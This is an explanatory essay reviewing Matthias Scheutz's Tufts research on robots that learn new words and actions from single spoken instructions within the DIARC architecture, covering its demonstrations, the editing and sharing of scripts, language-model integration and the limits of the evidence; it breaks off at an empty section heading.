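# Matthias Scheutz's work on robots that learn from spoken instructions

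## What it means to teach a robot by telling it

Matthias Scheutz, a computer and cognitive scientist at Tufts University in Massachusetts, builds robots that people can teach by talking to them. He directs the university's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory and holds a doctorate in philosophy from Vienna (1995) and a joint doctorate in cognitive science and computer science from Indiana (1999) (Tufts HRI Lab, *Our Team*; Tufts School of Engineering, *Matthias Scheutz*). Robotics Summit, an industry conference, lists him as president and chief executive of Thinking Robots, a company that worked with his laboratory on a robot that carries food to tables in a campus pub (Tufts School of Engineering, *Robot serves orders in the Tufts Pop-Up Pub*). He therefore has a commercial interest in the approach, and most of the evidence for it comes from his own group.

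Scheutz's approach is instruction-based one-shot learning. A person describes a new object or action once, in ordinary language, and the robot can then recognize the object or carry out the action without a set of training examples. *Learning to Recognize Novel Objects in One Shot through Human-Robot Interactions* (Krause, Zillich and colleagues, 2014) points out that on urgent missions such as urban search and rescue, nobody has a data set of everything the robot will meet, or the time to train on one. *Dialogue-Based Task Instructions and Modifications for Industrial Robots* (Scheutz, Oosterveld and colleagues, 2024) argues for teaching factory robots by dialogue because small businesses struggle to keep paying for robot programmers.

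### Where an unknown word stops a robot

Suppose someone asks a robot for the medkit, but nobody has ever programmed that word. In *Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Scheutz, Krause and colleagues (2017) describe where such a request can fail, starting with speech recognition. A standard recognizer can usually detect that a sound matches nothing in its vocabulary, but it cannot add the word on the spot. If the word is in the vocabulary, the parser may have no part of speech for it, and so no grammar rule to apply. If the grammar is there, the meaning may be missing. Even a robot that has a symbol for "medkit" may have nothing to link that symbol to what its camera picks up or to the arm movements needed to grasp the object.

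Earlier systems got round this by building in some of the knowledge the robot would otherwise have had to learn. The robot in *Using Dialog and Human Observations to Dictate Tasks* (Rybski, Stolarz and Yoon, 2008) could learn a procedure from spoken steps, but it worked with a fixed vocabulary. In other systems, the recognizer already held the new word, or the parser already had a category for it. Scheutz and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that no existing system, including their own earlier robots, could learn every aspect of a word in one go.

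### The definition

The 2017 definition starts with the sentence used to teach the robot a new word. The robot already has three sets of expressions: Wo, for objects, their properties and their parts; Wr, for relations among those parts; and Wv, for actions, sequences of actions and ways of modifying an action. An utterance U(w, Wo, Wr, Wv) is a definition of the new word w if U marks w as the word being defined, with a phrase like "A table is..." or "I will teach you how to pick up...", and if the rest of U combines expressions from the three sets so that its meaning follows from theirs.

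The paper's example is "A medical kit is a white box with red cross on it and a ...". The words "A ... is" mark "medical kit" as w. "White", "red", "box", "cross" and "handle" come from Wo, and "on" and "on top" come from Wr. No words come from Wv, because the sentence describes no action. Krause and colleagues had already used a version without the handle, which their robot turned into a logical formula about two unknown objects, X and Y. The terms `color(X, white)` and `type(X, box)` describe X as a white box. Two more terms of the same form describe Y as a red cross, and the last term, `on(Y, X)`, places the cross on the box.

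The handle would add a third object, Z, in the same way, with the terms `type(Z, handle)` and `onTop(Z, X)`. A medical kit is then anything that satisfies all the terms. The robot can also learn actions from definitions. "To follow means to stay within one meter of me" gives it a procedure, provided it already understands everything after "means".

On this account, a robot learns w by storing its sound and grammar, working out the meaning of the rest of the sentence, and tying each piece of that meaning to the detector or movement that handles it. Scheutz and colleagues also require that the result fit in with what the robot already has, be usable immediately, and be transferable to other robots with the same architecture.

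Under this definition, a robot learns by recombining what it can already detect and do. Every expression after "is" needs a working detector or action behind it, or a definition that eventually leads back to one. How much a robot can learn from a sentence therefore depends heavily on what engineers built into it beforehand. The robot also takes descriptions literally. When Krause's group described the medkit's cross as red, the robot treated that color as part of what makes something a medkit. It would accept a radioactive symbol of any color on a yellow box, because the group's description of that object left out the symbol's color.

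"One-shot learning" usually means something different in machine vision, where a system sees one or a few labeled examples of a category and has to recognize new members of it, typically using statistical regularities from categories it has trained on before. Scheutz and colleagues object that several methods under this name need multiple trials. Krause and colleagues note that a robot could in principle learn to recognize an object from instruction alone, without ever having seen an example, if the description were unambiguous and the robot already knew every concept in it.

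But plants, rock formations and many other things are hard to describe, because few people could break their irregular shapes down into named parts. Krause and colleagues would still train on data for these. A spoken definition could then use a flower detector trained on many images, with a flower bed defined as "multiple flowers in a row". For this reason, they present instruction as a complement to data-driven learning, which seems right, since their own method needs existing detectors.

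In learning from demonstration, the other obvious alternative, a person performs a task or moves the robot's arm through it, and the robot infers which movements go with which situations. This suits skills that are hard to put into words. But the robot usually needs several demonstrations, because it can't tell from one which features mattered. The learned skill also has no name until somebody gives it one, whereas a spoken lesson supplies the name along with the steps.

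### DIARC

The robots in this work run on DIARC, a cognitive robotic architecture that combines reasoning, language, perception and movement in one control system. The letters stand for "distributed", "integrated", "affect", "reflection" and "cognition", though the order of the words varies between papers. Scheutz has worked on DIARC for more than twenty years.

DIARC consists of separate programs, called components, including ones for speech recognition, parsing, dialogue, inference, vision, goals and actions, and planning. The 2014 experiment shows how they work together. When a person asked "Do you see a medkit?", the recognizer passed the words to the parser, which produced `see(self, medkit)`. Rules in the dialogue system converted this literal yes-or-no question into a goal, `goal(self, found(self, medkit))`, since a robot has to look for a thing before it can answer. The goal manager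 searched its stored actions for one that would achieve the goal and chose "find", which begins by requesting the vision system's internal identifier for medkits. The vision system had none, so the goal manager reported the failure to the dialogue manager, and the robot asked what a medkit looks like.

The components always exchange logical expressions of this kind, which Scheutz, Williams and colleagues call a "common currency" in *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*. Internally, each component can use its own format. The vision system uses maps of salient image regions, and the parser uses graphs of grammatical dependencies. Every component has to tolerate incomplete information, so that a symbol like `medkit` can travel through the system before any part of the robot can recognize a medkit. The goal manager keeps two kinds of action: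 primitive actions, which are built in, and action scripts, which combine primitives and other scripts using loops and conditionals. Each action has conditions that must hold before, during and after it runs. The goal manager also checks that the action is not forbidden, and this check is the basis for the refusals discussed in a later section.

Scheutz and his co-authors contrast DIARC with Soar and ACT-R, two older architectures that grew out of research on human thinking. Both began with a production system, a store of if-then rules that fire when they match the contents of a working memory. Modules in such architectures typically communicate through that memory (in ACT-R, through buffers attached to the rule system), often on a fixed cycle of 50 or 100 milliseconds. DIARC has no system-wide cycle or central memory. Its components keep their own records and run in parallel at different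 speeds, with vision tied to the camera's frame rate. Soar originally had one built-in learning mechanism, "chunking", and later gained others, while DIARC prescribes none and lets each component use its own.

The DIARC group counts the lack of a central bottleneck as an advantage, but it makes new words harder to learn. A word's sound belongs in the speech recognizer, its grammar in the parser and the appearance of what it refers to in the vision system, so the group had to modify almost every component before a robot could learn a word from scratch.

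### The steps to 2017

The first stage was to make robots understand ordinary spoken directions, before teaching them new words. In studies with human pairs, one person used a map to direct another, over an audio link, through an unfamiliar environment scattered with colored boxes. Scheutz's *Robust Natural Language Dialogues for Instruction Tasks* reported that 280 words covered 80 percent of what the participants said and 712 covered all of it, but the speech was full of corrections, missing verbs and phrases that made sense only to someone who knew the task. *Robust Spoken Instruction Understanding for HRI* (Cantrell, Scheutz and colleagues, 2010) presented a trainable parser that turned such speech into logical form. A robot told to "go to, ah, first, no, go to the end of the hallway" discarded the false start and went. Told to get "the yellow block" when it could see two, it asked which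 one, because "the" with a singular noun translates into a formula that exactly one object may satisfy.

Cantrell, Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2011) moved on to teaching actions in *Learning Actions from Human-Robot Dialogues*. The 2017 paper cites this system, rather harshly, as an example of approaches that learn simple behaviors but not complex sequences.

A year later Cantrell, Talamadupula and colleagues, in *Tell me when and why to do it!*, connected speech to the robot's planner, the program that works out which actions lead to a goal. Their robot searched rooms along a corridor but could not get past a closed door. An operator told it how in one sentence, which the language system split into a precondition ("you are at a closed door"), an action ("you push it one meter") and a result ("you will be in the room"). The sentence doesn't specify what "it" is or which room is meant. "It"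 could only be the door, the one object mentioned so far. To identify the room, the robot used a stored rule that every door connects to one. The goal manager then passed the new capability to the planner, which restarted its search for a plan, and the robot pushed through closed doors to look for a red box.

The researchers also asked ten untrained people to tell the robot how to enter rooms with closed doors. The system parsed seven of the ten answers, but only half contained anything the robot could use as a precondition or a result, and nobody said how far to push. One person told it to push on every wall it found. Cantrell and colleagues concluded that the system was unlikely to work with complete novices, though they thought a trained rescue operator would manage. The test was very small, with ten people and one task, but it showed that people leave out information the robot needs,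 a problem that better speech recognition would not fix.

In the 2014 experiment, Krause and colleagues moved from teaching actions to teaching objects. They put a PR2, a two-armed research robot, in front of a table of objects it had no names for. When the robot asked what a medkit looks like, the instructor said it was a white box with a red cross on it. The vision system divided the resulting formula into three searches, for white boxes, for red crosses, and for pairs in which the cross was on the box. "Red cross" could have meant a solid object or a printed mark, but the robot had a detector only for the mark, so it looked for crosses on the surfaces of boxes. It found the medkit among the distractors. After someone moved the medkit and set it down in a different pose, the robot found it again and pointed to it.

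The researchers checked that the vision system could learn two more objects, the yellow box with the radioactive symbol and an orange cylinder with a biohazard symbol, so the evidence covers only three objects. The group presents the work as a proof of concept, gives no success rates, and admits that it does not know how many objects it would take to show that the method generalizes. The gap in the robot's knowledge was also narrow, since the recognizer and the parser handled "medkit" without trouble and only the vision system had nothing to match the word.

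### Instruction in Soar

Teaching machines through dialogue predates this work. In 1995, Huffman and Laird's *Flexibly Instructable Agents* described a program called Instructo-Soar. When told to push a green button, the program replied that the task was new and asked how to do it. The instructor then took it through the steps, and the program asked about any that were also unfamiliar, so a person could build up a task in whatever order came naturally. Huffman calculated that there are more than 100 ways to teach a procedure of six basic actions like this. The program also accepted rules for situations that had not come up yet, such as never grasping red blocks. It used its knowledge of the effects of actions to try to explain why each instructed step helped toward the goal, and it learned something more general than the steps themselves from the explanation.

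Rosie, a later agent built in Soar, asks for the goal when it hears an unfamiliar verb. Mininger and Laird (2016) describe a version on a mobile robot in *Interactively Learning Strategies for Handling References to Unseen or Unknown Objects*. If the verb is "deliver", the instructor might answer that Alice should be holding the package. Rosie then searches for a sequence of known actions that would achieve this, and asks for advice if it finds none. Once it has succeeded, it stores a policy for choosing the right action next time. This partly addresses a difficulty in Cantrell's study, where novices had to state an action's conditions and results without being asked, and half of them did not. Rosie asks for the result and works out much of the rest from its models of what actions do.

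The Soar work took more for granted in hearing and seeing. Huffman and Laird write that they did not focus on how language maps onto the agent's internal representation, and used fairly standard techniques for it. Rosie's instructors typed into a chat window, the robot identified objects by printed markers, and a person had to lift things on and off the robot. Rosie therefore received a new verb as correctly spelled text. The robots in the 2017 experiments, which learned to pick up a knife by its handle and to do a squat, had to start from the sound of an unfamiliar word.

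## How one spoken exchange becomes knowledge the robot can use

The longer of the two 2017 demonstrations begins with the command "Pick up the knife by the handle". The robot can already recognize knives and pick things up, but it has never heard the word "handle". Scheutz and colleagues trace the command through DIARC, component by component, until the robot lifts the knife by the handle. In the other demonstration, a person teaches a robot to squat. The paper describing both demonstrations won the best paper award at AAMAS 2017, an international conference on autonomous agents.

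### From a sound to a noun

The robot's ordinary speech recognizer identifies every word of the command except "handle". A second recognizer, which Scheutz's group added for such cases, then processes the unidentified sound. This nearest-neighbor recognizer stores an example of how each learned word sounds and identifies a new sound by finding the closest example. None of its examples is close to "handle", so it saves the sound under a new label, UT1 (for "unknown token").

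Adding a word this way takes constant time, however many words the robot has learned, because nothing needs retraining. Looking a word up takes time proportional to the number of stored words, since the recognizer compares the incoming sound with each of them. The recognizer must also give the word the same label when the teacher repeats it, perhaps a little faster or louder. If it created a new label, UT2, the teacher's explanation would attach to UT2, and the original command would still contain a word without a meaning.

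The parser now has to find a grammatical role for UT1. It uses a combinatory categorial grammar, in which every word has a type that determines what it can combine with. Sadeghi, Oosterveld and colleagues list rules for a later version of the system in *Acquisition of Word-Object Associations from Human-Robot and Human-Human Dialogues*. In those rules, "the" has the type NP/N, which means it combines with a noun (N) on its right to form a noun phrase (NP). UT1 comes after "the", so if the sentence is grammatical, UT1 must be a noun. The parser can then produce `pickUp(self, partOf(UT1, knife))`, where `self` is the robot and `partOf(UT1, knife)` means the UT1 that is part of the knife.

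This inference works only if the person spoke grammatically, and the participants in Scheutz's earlier dialogue studies often didn't. When it works, the robot has a complete command to pick up a knife by a part called UT1, but no information about what that part looks like.

### "But what is a handle?"

The robot says "OK" before any component has checked whether the robot can find a handle. The command becomes a goal, which also specifies the robot's left arm. Picking something up requires a place to grip it, so the action manager requests a grasp point on the UT1 of the knife from the vision system. The vision system has nothing stored under UT1, so the search fails, which causes the pick-up action to fail. The dialogue system then asks, "But what is a handle?"

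The robot can't pronounce UT1, because its speech synthesizer works from text and the recognizer has stored only a sound. It therefore plays back a recording of the teacher saying "handle" inside its synthetic sentence. Scheutz and colleagues call this "parroting" and admit that it sounds funny. The robot also can't make the word plural or change its stress. A robot could instead ask the teacher to spell the word, which would give the synthesizer text to work from.

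The teacher answers, "The orange part of the knife is the handle." The recognizer matches the last word to UT1, and the parser produces `is(UT1, partOf(orange, knife))`. Because the sentence is about something visible, a rule in the dialogue system changes `is` to `looksLike` and stores the result as a fact. The vision system has a standing request for all new facts of the form `looksLike(X, Y)`, so it receives this one immediately. From then on, a search for UT1 starts the modules the robot already has for "orange", "knife" and "part of".

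In the demonstration, the teacher then repeats the original command. This time the search succeeds, and the vision system returns a scene graph, a network whose nodes are objects and parts of objects and whose links are the relations between them. Each label in the graph, such as "knife" or "orange", has a confidence value between 0 and 1.

The robot still has to decide where to put its fingers. It uses a method that doesn't need a model of the object, from *High precision grasp pose detection in dense clutter* by Gualtieri, ten Pas and colleagues (2016). The program generates several thousand possible hand positions from a depth camera's point cloud. It keeps those in which the hand is clear of obstacles and has part of the object between its fingers. A four-layer neural network then scores them by how likely the grip is to hold. The robot chooses one of the high-scoring grasps on the orange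 part, closes its hand and lifts.

The robot learned the word "handle" from one spoken sentence and uses that lesson to decide which of its existing grasps to prefer. Learning to grasp took much more training. In one experiment, Gualtieri and colleagues trained the grasping network on about 185,000 labeled grasps.

### Teaching a squat

In the knife example, the robot came across an unknown word while trying to follow an instruction. The squat lesson instead starts with an announcement, "I will teach you how to do a squat", and the opening phrase makes the action manager start recording. The wording also determines what information the new action needs. "Do a squat" involves only the robot, so the action gets one slot, for the actor. "I will teach you how to empty the box" would add a slot for an object.

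The teacher then says "Raise your hands", "Crouch", "Stand up" and "Lower your hands", and the robot answers "OK" each time. While recording, the action manager tracks known changes, such as the position of the arms after an instruction to lift them. The recording ends when the teacher says "That is how you do a squat". The action manager then assembles a script under the label UT0, with one actor, `a`, and these steps: `raise-hand(a,all)`, `crouch(a)`, `stand-up(a)` and `lower-hand(a,all)`. It uses `all` because the teacher said "hands", in the plural. When the teacher says "Do a squat", the robot retrieves the script and runs it.

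The robot could already perform all four movements, and it learned their order and a name for the sequence. Scheutz and colleagues point out that a PR2, which has no legs, could learn the same script but not carry it out. The group later used a dialogue about squatting to show a robot refusing an instruction.

### A lesson inside a lesson

*Recursive Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning* (Scheutz, Krause and colleagues, 2018), a short follow-up paper, describes a lesson that itself contains an unknown action. A robot has just learned what a plate is, and a person tells it to "pass the plate". The word "pass" is new, so the parser receives "UT1 the plate" and infers that UT1 is an action performed on an object. The robot has no script for this action and tells the person so.

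The teacher starts a lesson on passing, but the robot doesn't know the first step, "Pick up the plate", either. So the teacher opens another lesson inside the first one and tells the robot to find the plate, grab it and move it up. The teacher ends this inner lesson by saying "That is how you pick up the plate", then finishes the outer one with "Move the plate forward" and "Release the plate". The robot now has two new scripts, and the passing script uses picking up as a step.

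The knife robot could pick things up from the start, while the plate robot had to learn how from smaller actions. Engineers choose how small the built-in actions are, and smaller ones leave more for the teacher to spell out. In the plate lesson, the teacher has to say "First, find the plate", because otherwise the finished script would not include looking for a plate. According to the paper describing that lesson, the robot could work out that it needs this step from a failed attempt, but the system did not yet do so.

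The taught version of passing also has no recipient. The robot moves the plate forward and lets go, and the teacher never tells it to check that someone is holding the other side. The paper calls this a simplified version and mentions a more complex one that includes the recipient. A person would probably not think to mention either point, since anyone who has passed a plate takes both for granted.

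### What one lesson leaves out

Scheutz and colleagues are clear that the robot learns only that the orange part of this knife is a handle, not what handles are in general. The same definition would fail on a knife with a black handle and wouldn't help the robot find the handle of a mug. Similarly, if a person shows a robot a mug and names it, the robot can't tell whether the color matters without more examples or another sentence. Scheutz and colleagues suggest that such lessons could also supply labeled examples for ordinary training, through which the robot would then learn the general category.

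The Trustees of Tufts College's patent filing *Systems and methods enabling online one-shot learning and generalization by intelligent systems*, which goes back to a May 2016 application, describes a system that may extend a learned script to objects with similar attributes without further instruction. Neither the knife nor the squat demonstration tests this.

Teachers also have to use the right sentence patterns. The 2017 paper prints a grammar with seven types of utterance, including commands, definitions, and phrases that open or close a lesson. "Grab the mug by the handle" fits one of the patterns. Engineers can add verbs and objects, but much of the surrounding wording is fixed. In the printed grammar, "this is how you" opens a lesson and "that is how you" closes one, so someone who had not seen the grammar could easily mix them up. The group later used language models to loosen this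 restriction.

Sadeghi and colleagues, who worked in the same laboratory, wrote more bluntly that teaching a robot a large variety of objects this way is not feasible. The teacher and the robot have to attend to each other and to the object, the teacher can introduce only one word at a time, and a large vocabulary would take many hours. If the teacher names an object by showing it, no other object should be nearby to cause confusion.

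Their solution was to add a slower kind of learning, in which the robot collects evidence about which words tend to come up when which objects are in view. In their demonstration, a person taught the robot the word "plate" directly, then put a bottle next to the plate and said "Point to the bottle". The robot already had a word for the plate, so it paired the one unknown noun with the one unnamed object and pointed correctly. It can revise words it has picked up this way, but it treats explicitly taught words as settled, which makes sense as long as the teacher is right.

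The 2017 method likewise adds knowledge without changing what is already stored. Scheutz and colleagues argue that this lets one robot send a lesson directly to another, and they contrast it with neural networks, where new training can alter old knowledge. They concede that the robot's knowledge stays consistent only if its teachers are consistent.

### "Nearly 100%"

The evidence in the 2017 paper is two uncut videos, each showing a different lesson on a different robot. The 2018 paper adds one more. An uncut video is better evidence than an edited one because it shows the whole exchange in real time, with no repairs hidden by cuts. But it doesn't show how many attempts came before it.

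Scheutz and colleagues also report that both demonstrations had "a nearly 100% success rate" when someone repeated the command after the lesson, but they don't give the number of trials. Even a perfect record over a few trials is weak evidence. Ten successes out of ten would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate of 75 percent.

The success rate also measures how reliably the robot carries out a lesson, because the robot learned "handle" once and then picked up the knife repeatedly. The 2018 paper uses almost the same sentence, but its example is a robot that is "repeatedly taught how to pass an object". Repeated teaching would test learning and be a more interesting result, but this paper doesn't give counts either, and the rest of the sentence still refers to repetitions after the initial lesson.

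Gualtieri and colleagues tested the grasping method by having a Baxter, a two-armed research robot, clear piles of objects from a tray. It failed on 20 of 288 attempts, a success rate of about 93 percent. They wrote that methods of this kind were not yet reliable enough for wide use. The Tufts demonstration could plausibly have had a higher success rate, since a single knife is probably easier to grasp than objects in a cluttered tray. But the method works better when it has many good grasps to choose from, and a robot that must take the knife by its handle has fewer.

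### Whether more examples would prove anything

Scheutz and colleagues anticipated the objection that two lessons are too few. Their grammar can generate infinitely many definitions, so nobody could test them all. They argue that testing a random sample would make no sense either, just as nobody proves a multiplication algorithm correct by multiplying some numbers. If the algorithm is formally correct, another right answer doesn't make it more correct. They think individual runs can show only that an implementation works in practice, which they agree matters for robots. They offer the videos as evidence of this, and the grammar to specify what the system can learn.

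The argument is reasonable for part of the system. Once the parser has produced `is(UT1, partOf(orange, knife))`, the system stores the definition by applying explicit rules, which someone could check by reading them. We would learn little more about that step by testing "blade" and "lid" after "handle".

It is much weaker for the robot as a whole. A multiplication program receives exact numbers, whereas the robot has to match a sound to an earlier one and work from a camera image in which "orange" is a matter of degree. The parser also has to guess the type of the new word. The normal way to measure how often the system gets from a spoken sentence to the right behavior is to test it on a sample of sentences. A useful sample would include different speakers, words that sound alike (such as "handle" and "candle") and definitions of different lengths.

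Longer definitions give the robot more chances to make an error. The formula for "medkit" in the 2014 experiment had five terms. If, for illustration, the robot checked each term correctly 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all five right only about 77 percent of the time. A method could therefore look dependable with short definitions but do badly with long ones. According to the 2017 paper, very large definitions would eventually exceed the robot's computing resources. Ordinary recognition errors could become a problem well before that.

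The authors reply that robustness is a property of the individual components. If a robot learns the right definition of "handle" and then drops the knife, its grasping has failed, and they say that such failures should not count against one-shot learning. This distinction helps an engineer find what to fix, but it doesn't cover every failure. If the speech recognizer transcribes the second "handle" as a different word, or the parser labels a noun as a verb, the robot can't learn the definition in the first place. And a person who asks for a knife, handle first, needs every component to work.

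Three years earlier, Krause and colleagues, including Scheutz, had taken the more conventional view that a thorough evaluation would need a careful selection of different interaction scenarios and contexts. The 2017 paper ends by calling for a formal evaluation framework, arguing that the field had no agreed way to assess such systems. This is in some tension with the claim that sampling definitions is pointless, because a framework would presumably have to sample something.

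*Going Cognitive*, a later study by Frasca, Han and colleagues in Scheutz's group, reports trial counts for a task from a robotics competition, in which a mobile robot collects screws, gears and gearbox parts, puts them in a caddy and delivers it. An instructor taught DIARC the whole task by speech before the first run. The robot then completed all 15 runs from memory, though an operator had to step in once when it got stuck. The runs took 16.3 minutes on average, compared with 16.2 for a purpose-built program whose earlier version had won second prize in the competition. In another 15 runs, after a typed lesson, no operator had to step in.

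This is far better evidence that a taught task can run reliably. Both systems used the same detectors, movements and recovery routines, so the comparison isolates the effect of replacing a programmed sequence with a taught one. It is a small test of learning, though, because all 30 runs depended on two lessons, one spoken and one typed. The researchers had also added the task's nouns and verbs to the parser's dictionary and linked them to the robot's detectors and actions in advance, so the robot never had to work out an unfamiliar word like "handle".

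## Correcting and sharing taught skills, and adding language models

Because DIARC stores a taught skill as an action script, a person can change one step without teaching the whole skill again. In Scheutz's example, the owner of a household robot that already makes pancakes tells it to use soy milk instead of regular milk. He explains in Tufts University's *The Human-Robot Connection* that such a change can be temporary or permanent, and that the robot can use it immediately without forgetting older skills.

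Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling Fast Instruction-Based Modification of Learned Robot Skills*, explain that a neural network is harder to edit because it stores many skills in the same weights, so adjusting weights for the new recipe might damage other skills. In reinforcement learning, where a robot learns from rewards, further learning could undo a change to the robot's behavior if the reward stays the same.

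### Editing a script by voice

Besides its steps and conditions, each script has typed parameters (such as an agent or an object) and a list of what will be true if the action fails. In `HandOver`, for example, the first of two agents must be holding the object. It locates the second agent and moves the object toward them, the second agent grasps it, and the first lets go. *One-Shot Interaction Learning from Natural Language Instruction and Demonstration* (Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues, 2018) had already presented a framework that lets a robot learn actions involving several agents.

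A person can insert, delete or replace any step or condition. For the pancakes, the instruction would replace a step such as `add(self, milk, bowl)` with `add(self, soyMilk, bowl)`. The software changes only the first step that matches, so if the recipe had two identical steps for adding milk, the second would still use regular milk.

The pancake example is hypothetical, but Frasca and colleagues demonstrated four other edits on a PR2 and a Nao, a small humanoid robot. In one, the instructor asks for a knife, and the robot moves it straight forward and drops it out of reach. The instructor tells the robot to replace "move the knife forward" with "move the knife toward me", so the script also works for people standing elsewhere. This correction was easy because the instructor already knew the script's steps. Like the script from the plate lesson, the corrected one does not check that anyone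 is holding the object, although `HandOver` includes a step for this.

In the squat demonstration, the instructor had forgotten to teach the robot to lower its arms. He asked the robot to describe the action, heard which step was missing, and told the robot to add it after standing up. A third edit created a new action, "show", by copying the script for passing a knife and leaving out the release. The robot in that demonstration couldn't detect knives, so it couldn't perform the action, but it described the steps correctly.

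The last edit added a missing effect to the robot's pick-up script. The robot had picked up a knife but refused to hand it over, on the grounds that it was not holding one. The script did not state that picking up an object results in holding it, so the instructor supplied that fact in one sentence.

Frasca and colleagues also generated 50 random scripts, made nine random edits to each, and found that all 450 results matched edits made by hand. This is good evidence that the editing software works, but the test did not involve speech or a moving robot.

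The researchers ran an online study in which 31 people watched videos of robots making mistakes and suggested corrections. One robot dropped a knife, and a robotic arm threw away the cutlery along with the contents of a plate. Depending on the task, between 53 and 67 percent preferred correcting the robot by speech to using a programming language or a graphical interface. More than 90 percent agreed that they would trust a robot more if they could modify its behavior. But nobody in the study corrected a real robot, and the study had no comparison group with a robot that couldn't be modified, so these answers show only what people expected to feel. When given a list of possible corrections, 23 percent of participants failed to pick the right one for the dropped knife.

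At least 90 percent also wanted a warning if a change might affect the robot's other behaviors, a problem the group had not solved. Suppose a longer exercise uses the original squat script and needs the robot's arms to stay up between squats. If somebody then corrects the squat so that the arms come down, the longer exercise goes wrong. Frasca and colleagues write that such conflicts are hard to spot unless the changed script's effects contradict the conditions of the next step. The system keeps the original script if an edit changes its parameters, preconditions or effects, and otherwise overwrites it. The printed squat scripts list no effects, so the correction would apparently erase the version that the longer exercise needs.

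### Teach one, teach all

Robots can also send scripts to each other. *Teach One, Teach All* (2014) describes a demonstration with two robots, Cindy and Aandy, which both know what a medical kit is but not how to pick one up. A person teaches Cindy with speech and gesture: put your hand above the kit, palm up "like this", then close your hand and lift. Cindy has to store the hand's position relative to the handle, because a script tied to one spot would fail if someone moved the kit. The person then asks Cindy to tell Aandy how to do it. Cindy sends the script over the network, and Aandy can run it right away.

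This works because both robots run DIARC and can perform the steps. If a script relies on another script that the receiving robot lacks, the sender can send that script too, according to the patent filing by the Trustees of Tufts College. The filing also describes sharing between different kinds of machine, or through a central store online.

Scheutz estimated how much sharing could speed up robots' learning. He assumed that 10 percent of the world's 20 million service robots were connected, and that people taught each of those 2 million robots one item a day. Many lessons would overlap, leaving 1,000 distinct items. A connected robot would gain all 1,000 items a day instead of one, a speedup of three orders of magnitude. On these assumptions, 99.95 percent of the daily lessons (1,999,000 of 2 million) are duplicates. The paper's figure is 95 percent, which would be correct for 20,000 robots.

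The speedup equals the number of distinct items, so it depends on a figure that Scheutz chose for illustration. People would have to think of 1,000 new lessons every day to sustain the speedup, which would get harder once the robots had learned the common chores. The estimate also counts every item equally, although a lesson on stacking a dishwasher would be of little use to a factory robot.

A wrong lesson would spread just as fast. If someone had shared the original script for passing a knife, 2 million robots could have had it by the end of the day. A correction could be shared the same way, but someone would first have to notice the mistake, and the correction might break other scripts that relied on the old version. Scheutz, Krause and colleagues (2017) concede that shared knowledge may also conflict with the receiving robot's existing knowledge. For example, a new definition of "handle"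 would be added alongside the robot's existing one, and the two could be inconsistent. They left this problem for later work.

In the more recent *Sous Chef?*, Scheutz, Wyss and Peterson (2025) use dialogue to teach several robots different parts of a food-assembly task like those in fast-food restaurants. The robots work alongside several people and can immediately perform what they have learned. The abstract describes the teaching as quick but gives no teaching time, number of robots or success rate, so the result is hard to assess.

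*Building a General-Purpose Physical AI System for Food Manipulation (Part 2)* (Chef Robotics, 2026) describes a neural network trained on just over 25 hours of demonstrations to assemble a burrito bowl in under two minutes. The demonstrations took much longer than a conversation, but they also taught the physical skill of handling rice, lettuce and cheese with kitchen utensils, which a robot must already have before a spoken lesson.

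### Adding a language model

Large language models could let teachers speak without keeping to DIARC's fixed sentence patterns, because they handle ordinary speech much better. *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures* (Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to add one to a robot. The smallest change is to have the model rewrite free speech as simple English for the existing parser. A model can also replace a single component, such as the parser or the planner. It can take over all language processing, or even all of the robot's reasoning, leaving only perception and movement unchanged. The more a model replaces, the fewer formal guarantees remain, since the same request may not always produce the same result.

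Sarathy and colleagues compared the translator with a model that replaces the parser. They started with 300 simple sentences, each paired with its correct logical form, and set 100 aside for testing. They then used GPT-4 to rewrite the sentences in various styles, including polite, casual and hesitant speech and speech with mid-sentence corrections. They fine-tuned two small versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on the resulting 22,000 training examples.

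They scored the results with nine metrics, because a parse can be nearly right and still send the robot to the wrong object. For "put the red cup on the table", three metrics check that the output is in a valid format, identifies the sentence as an instruction, and uses the robot's exact name for the action, `puton`. Three more compare the descriptions in the output, such as `red` and `cup`, with the correct list. Another two check that each description belongs to the right object, so that the robot moves the red cup and not the table. The ninth applies only to translators and records whether the existing parser accepted the rewritten sentence.

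The translator did much worse than the model that replaced the parser. The group had expected it to do at least as well, which would have let the robot keep its readable grammar. With the larger model and a list of the robot's actions and object properties in the prompt, the parser's replacement named the right action in 98 percent of familiar cases and matched the descriptions to the right objects in 94 percent. The translator scored 73 and 70 percent, mainly because the existing parser rejected about a quarter of its sentences.

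Both methods did badly on actions newly added to the robot, which matter most for a robot that someone has just taught. The best parser model named the right action 23 percent of the time, and the translators never did. Sarathy and colleagues found no overall benefit from listing the available actions in the prompt. But for the larger parser model, the list raised correct action names from under 2 percent to 23 percent, so better models may well use it better. The group left out GPT-4 because it responded too slowly for conversation. These results therefore show a weakness of small, older models but provide little evidence about current ones.

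A language model that replaces the parser still produces a logical formula, which an engineer can read and the robot can check before acting. Sarathy and colleagues recommend such checks because language models sometimes produce made-up content. But checks catch only some mistakes. If a model turned "left of" into "right of", the robot would receive a valid command for the wrong action. The old parser can make mistakes too, but an engineer can trace them to a particular rule.

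*LLM-Augmented Incremental Language Parsing for Robotic Agents* (Abrams, Oelerich and Scheutz, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the robot uses an ordinary parser until it fails. A language model then suggests a new dictionary entry or grammar rule, guided by feedback from the rest of the system. The paper illustrates these repairs with examples, which leaves open how often the suggestions would be right. In related work, *Incremental Language Understanding for Online Motion Planning of Robot Manipulators* (Abrams, Oelerich and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that changed its planned motion while a person was still speaking.

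Scheutz and Krause (2026), in *Bridging Cognitive Robotics and Generative AI Protocols*, also consider the reverse arrangement, where an AI agent uses DIARC. They offer DIARC's actions through MCP, a standard way for AI models to call outside tools. They argue that DIARC can then check and supervise an agent's requests instead of just passing them on. If an agent requested a hand-over, DIARC could first confirm that the robot was holding something. This check depends on the conditions in the script, and the robot that refused to hand over a knife it was holding had an incomplete script.

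### Against vision-language-action models

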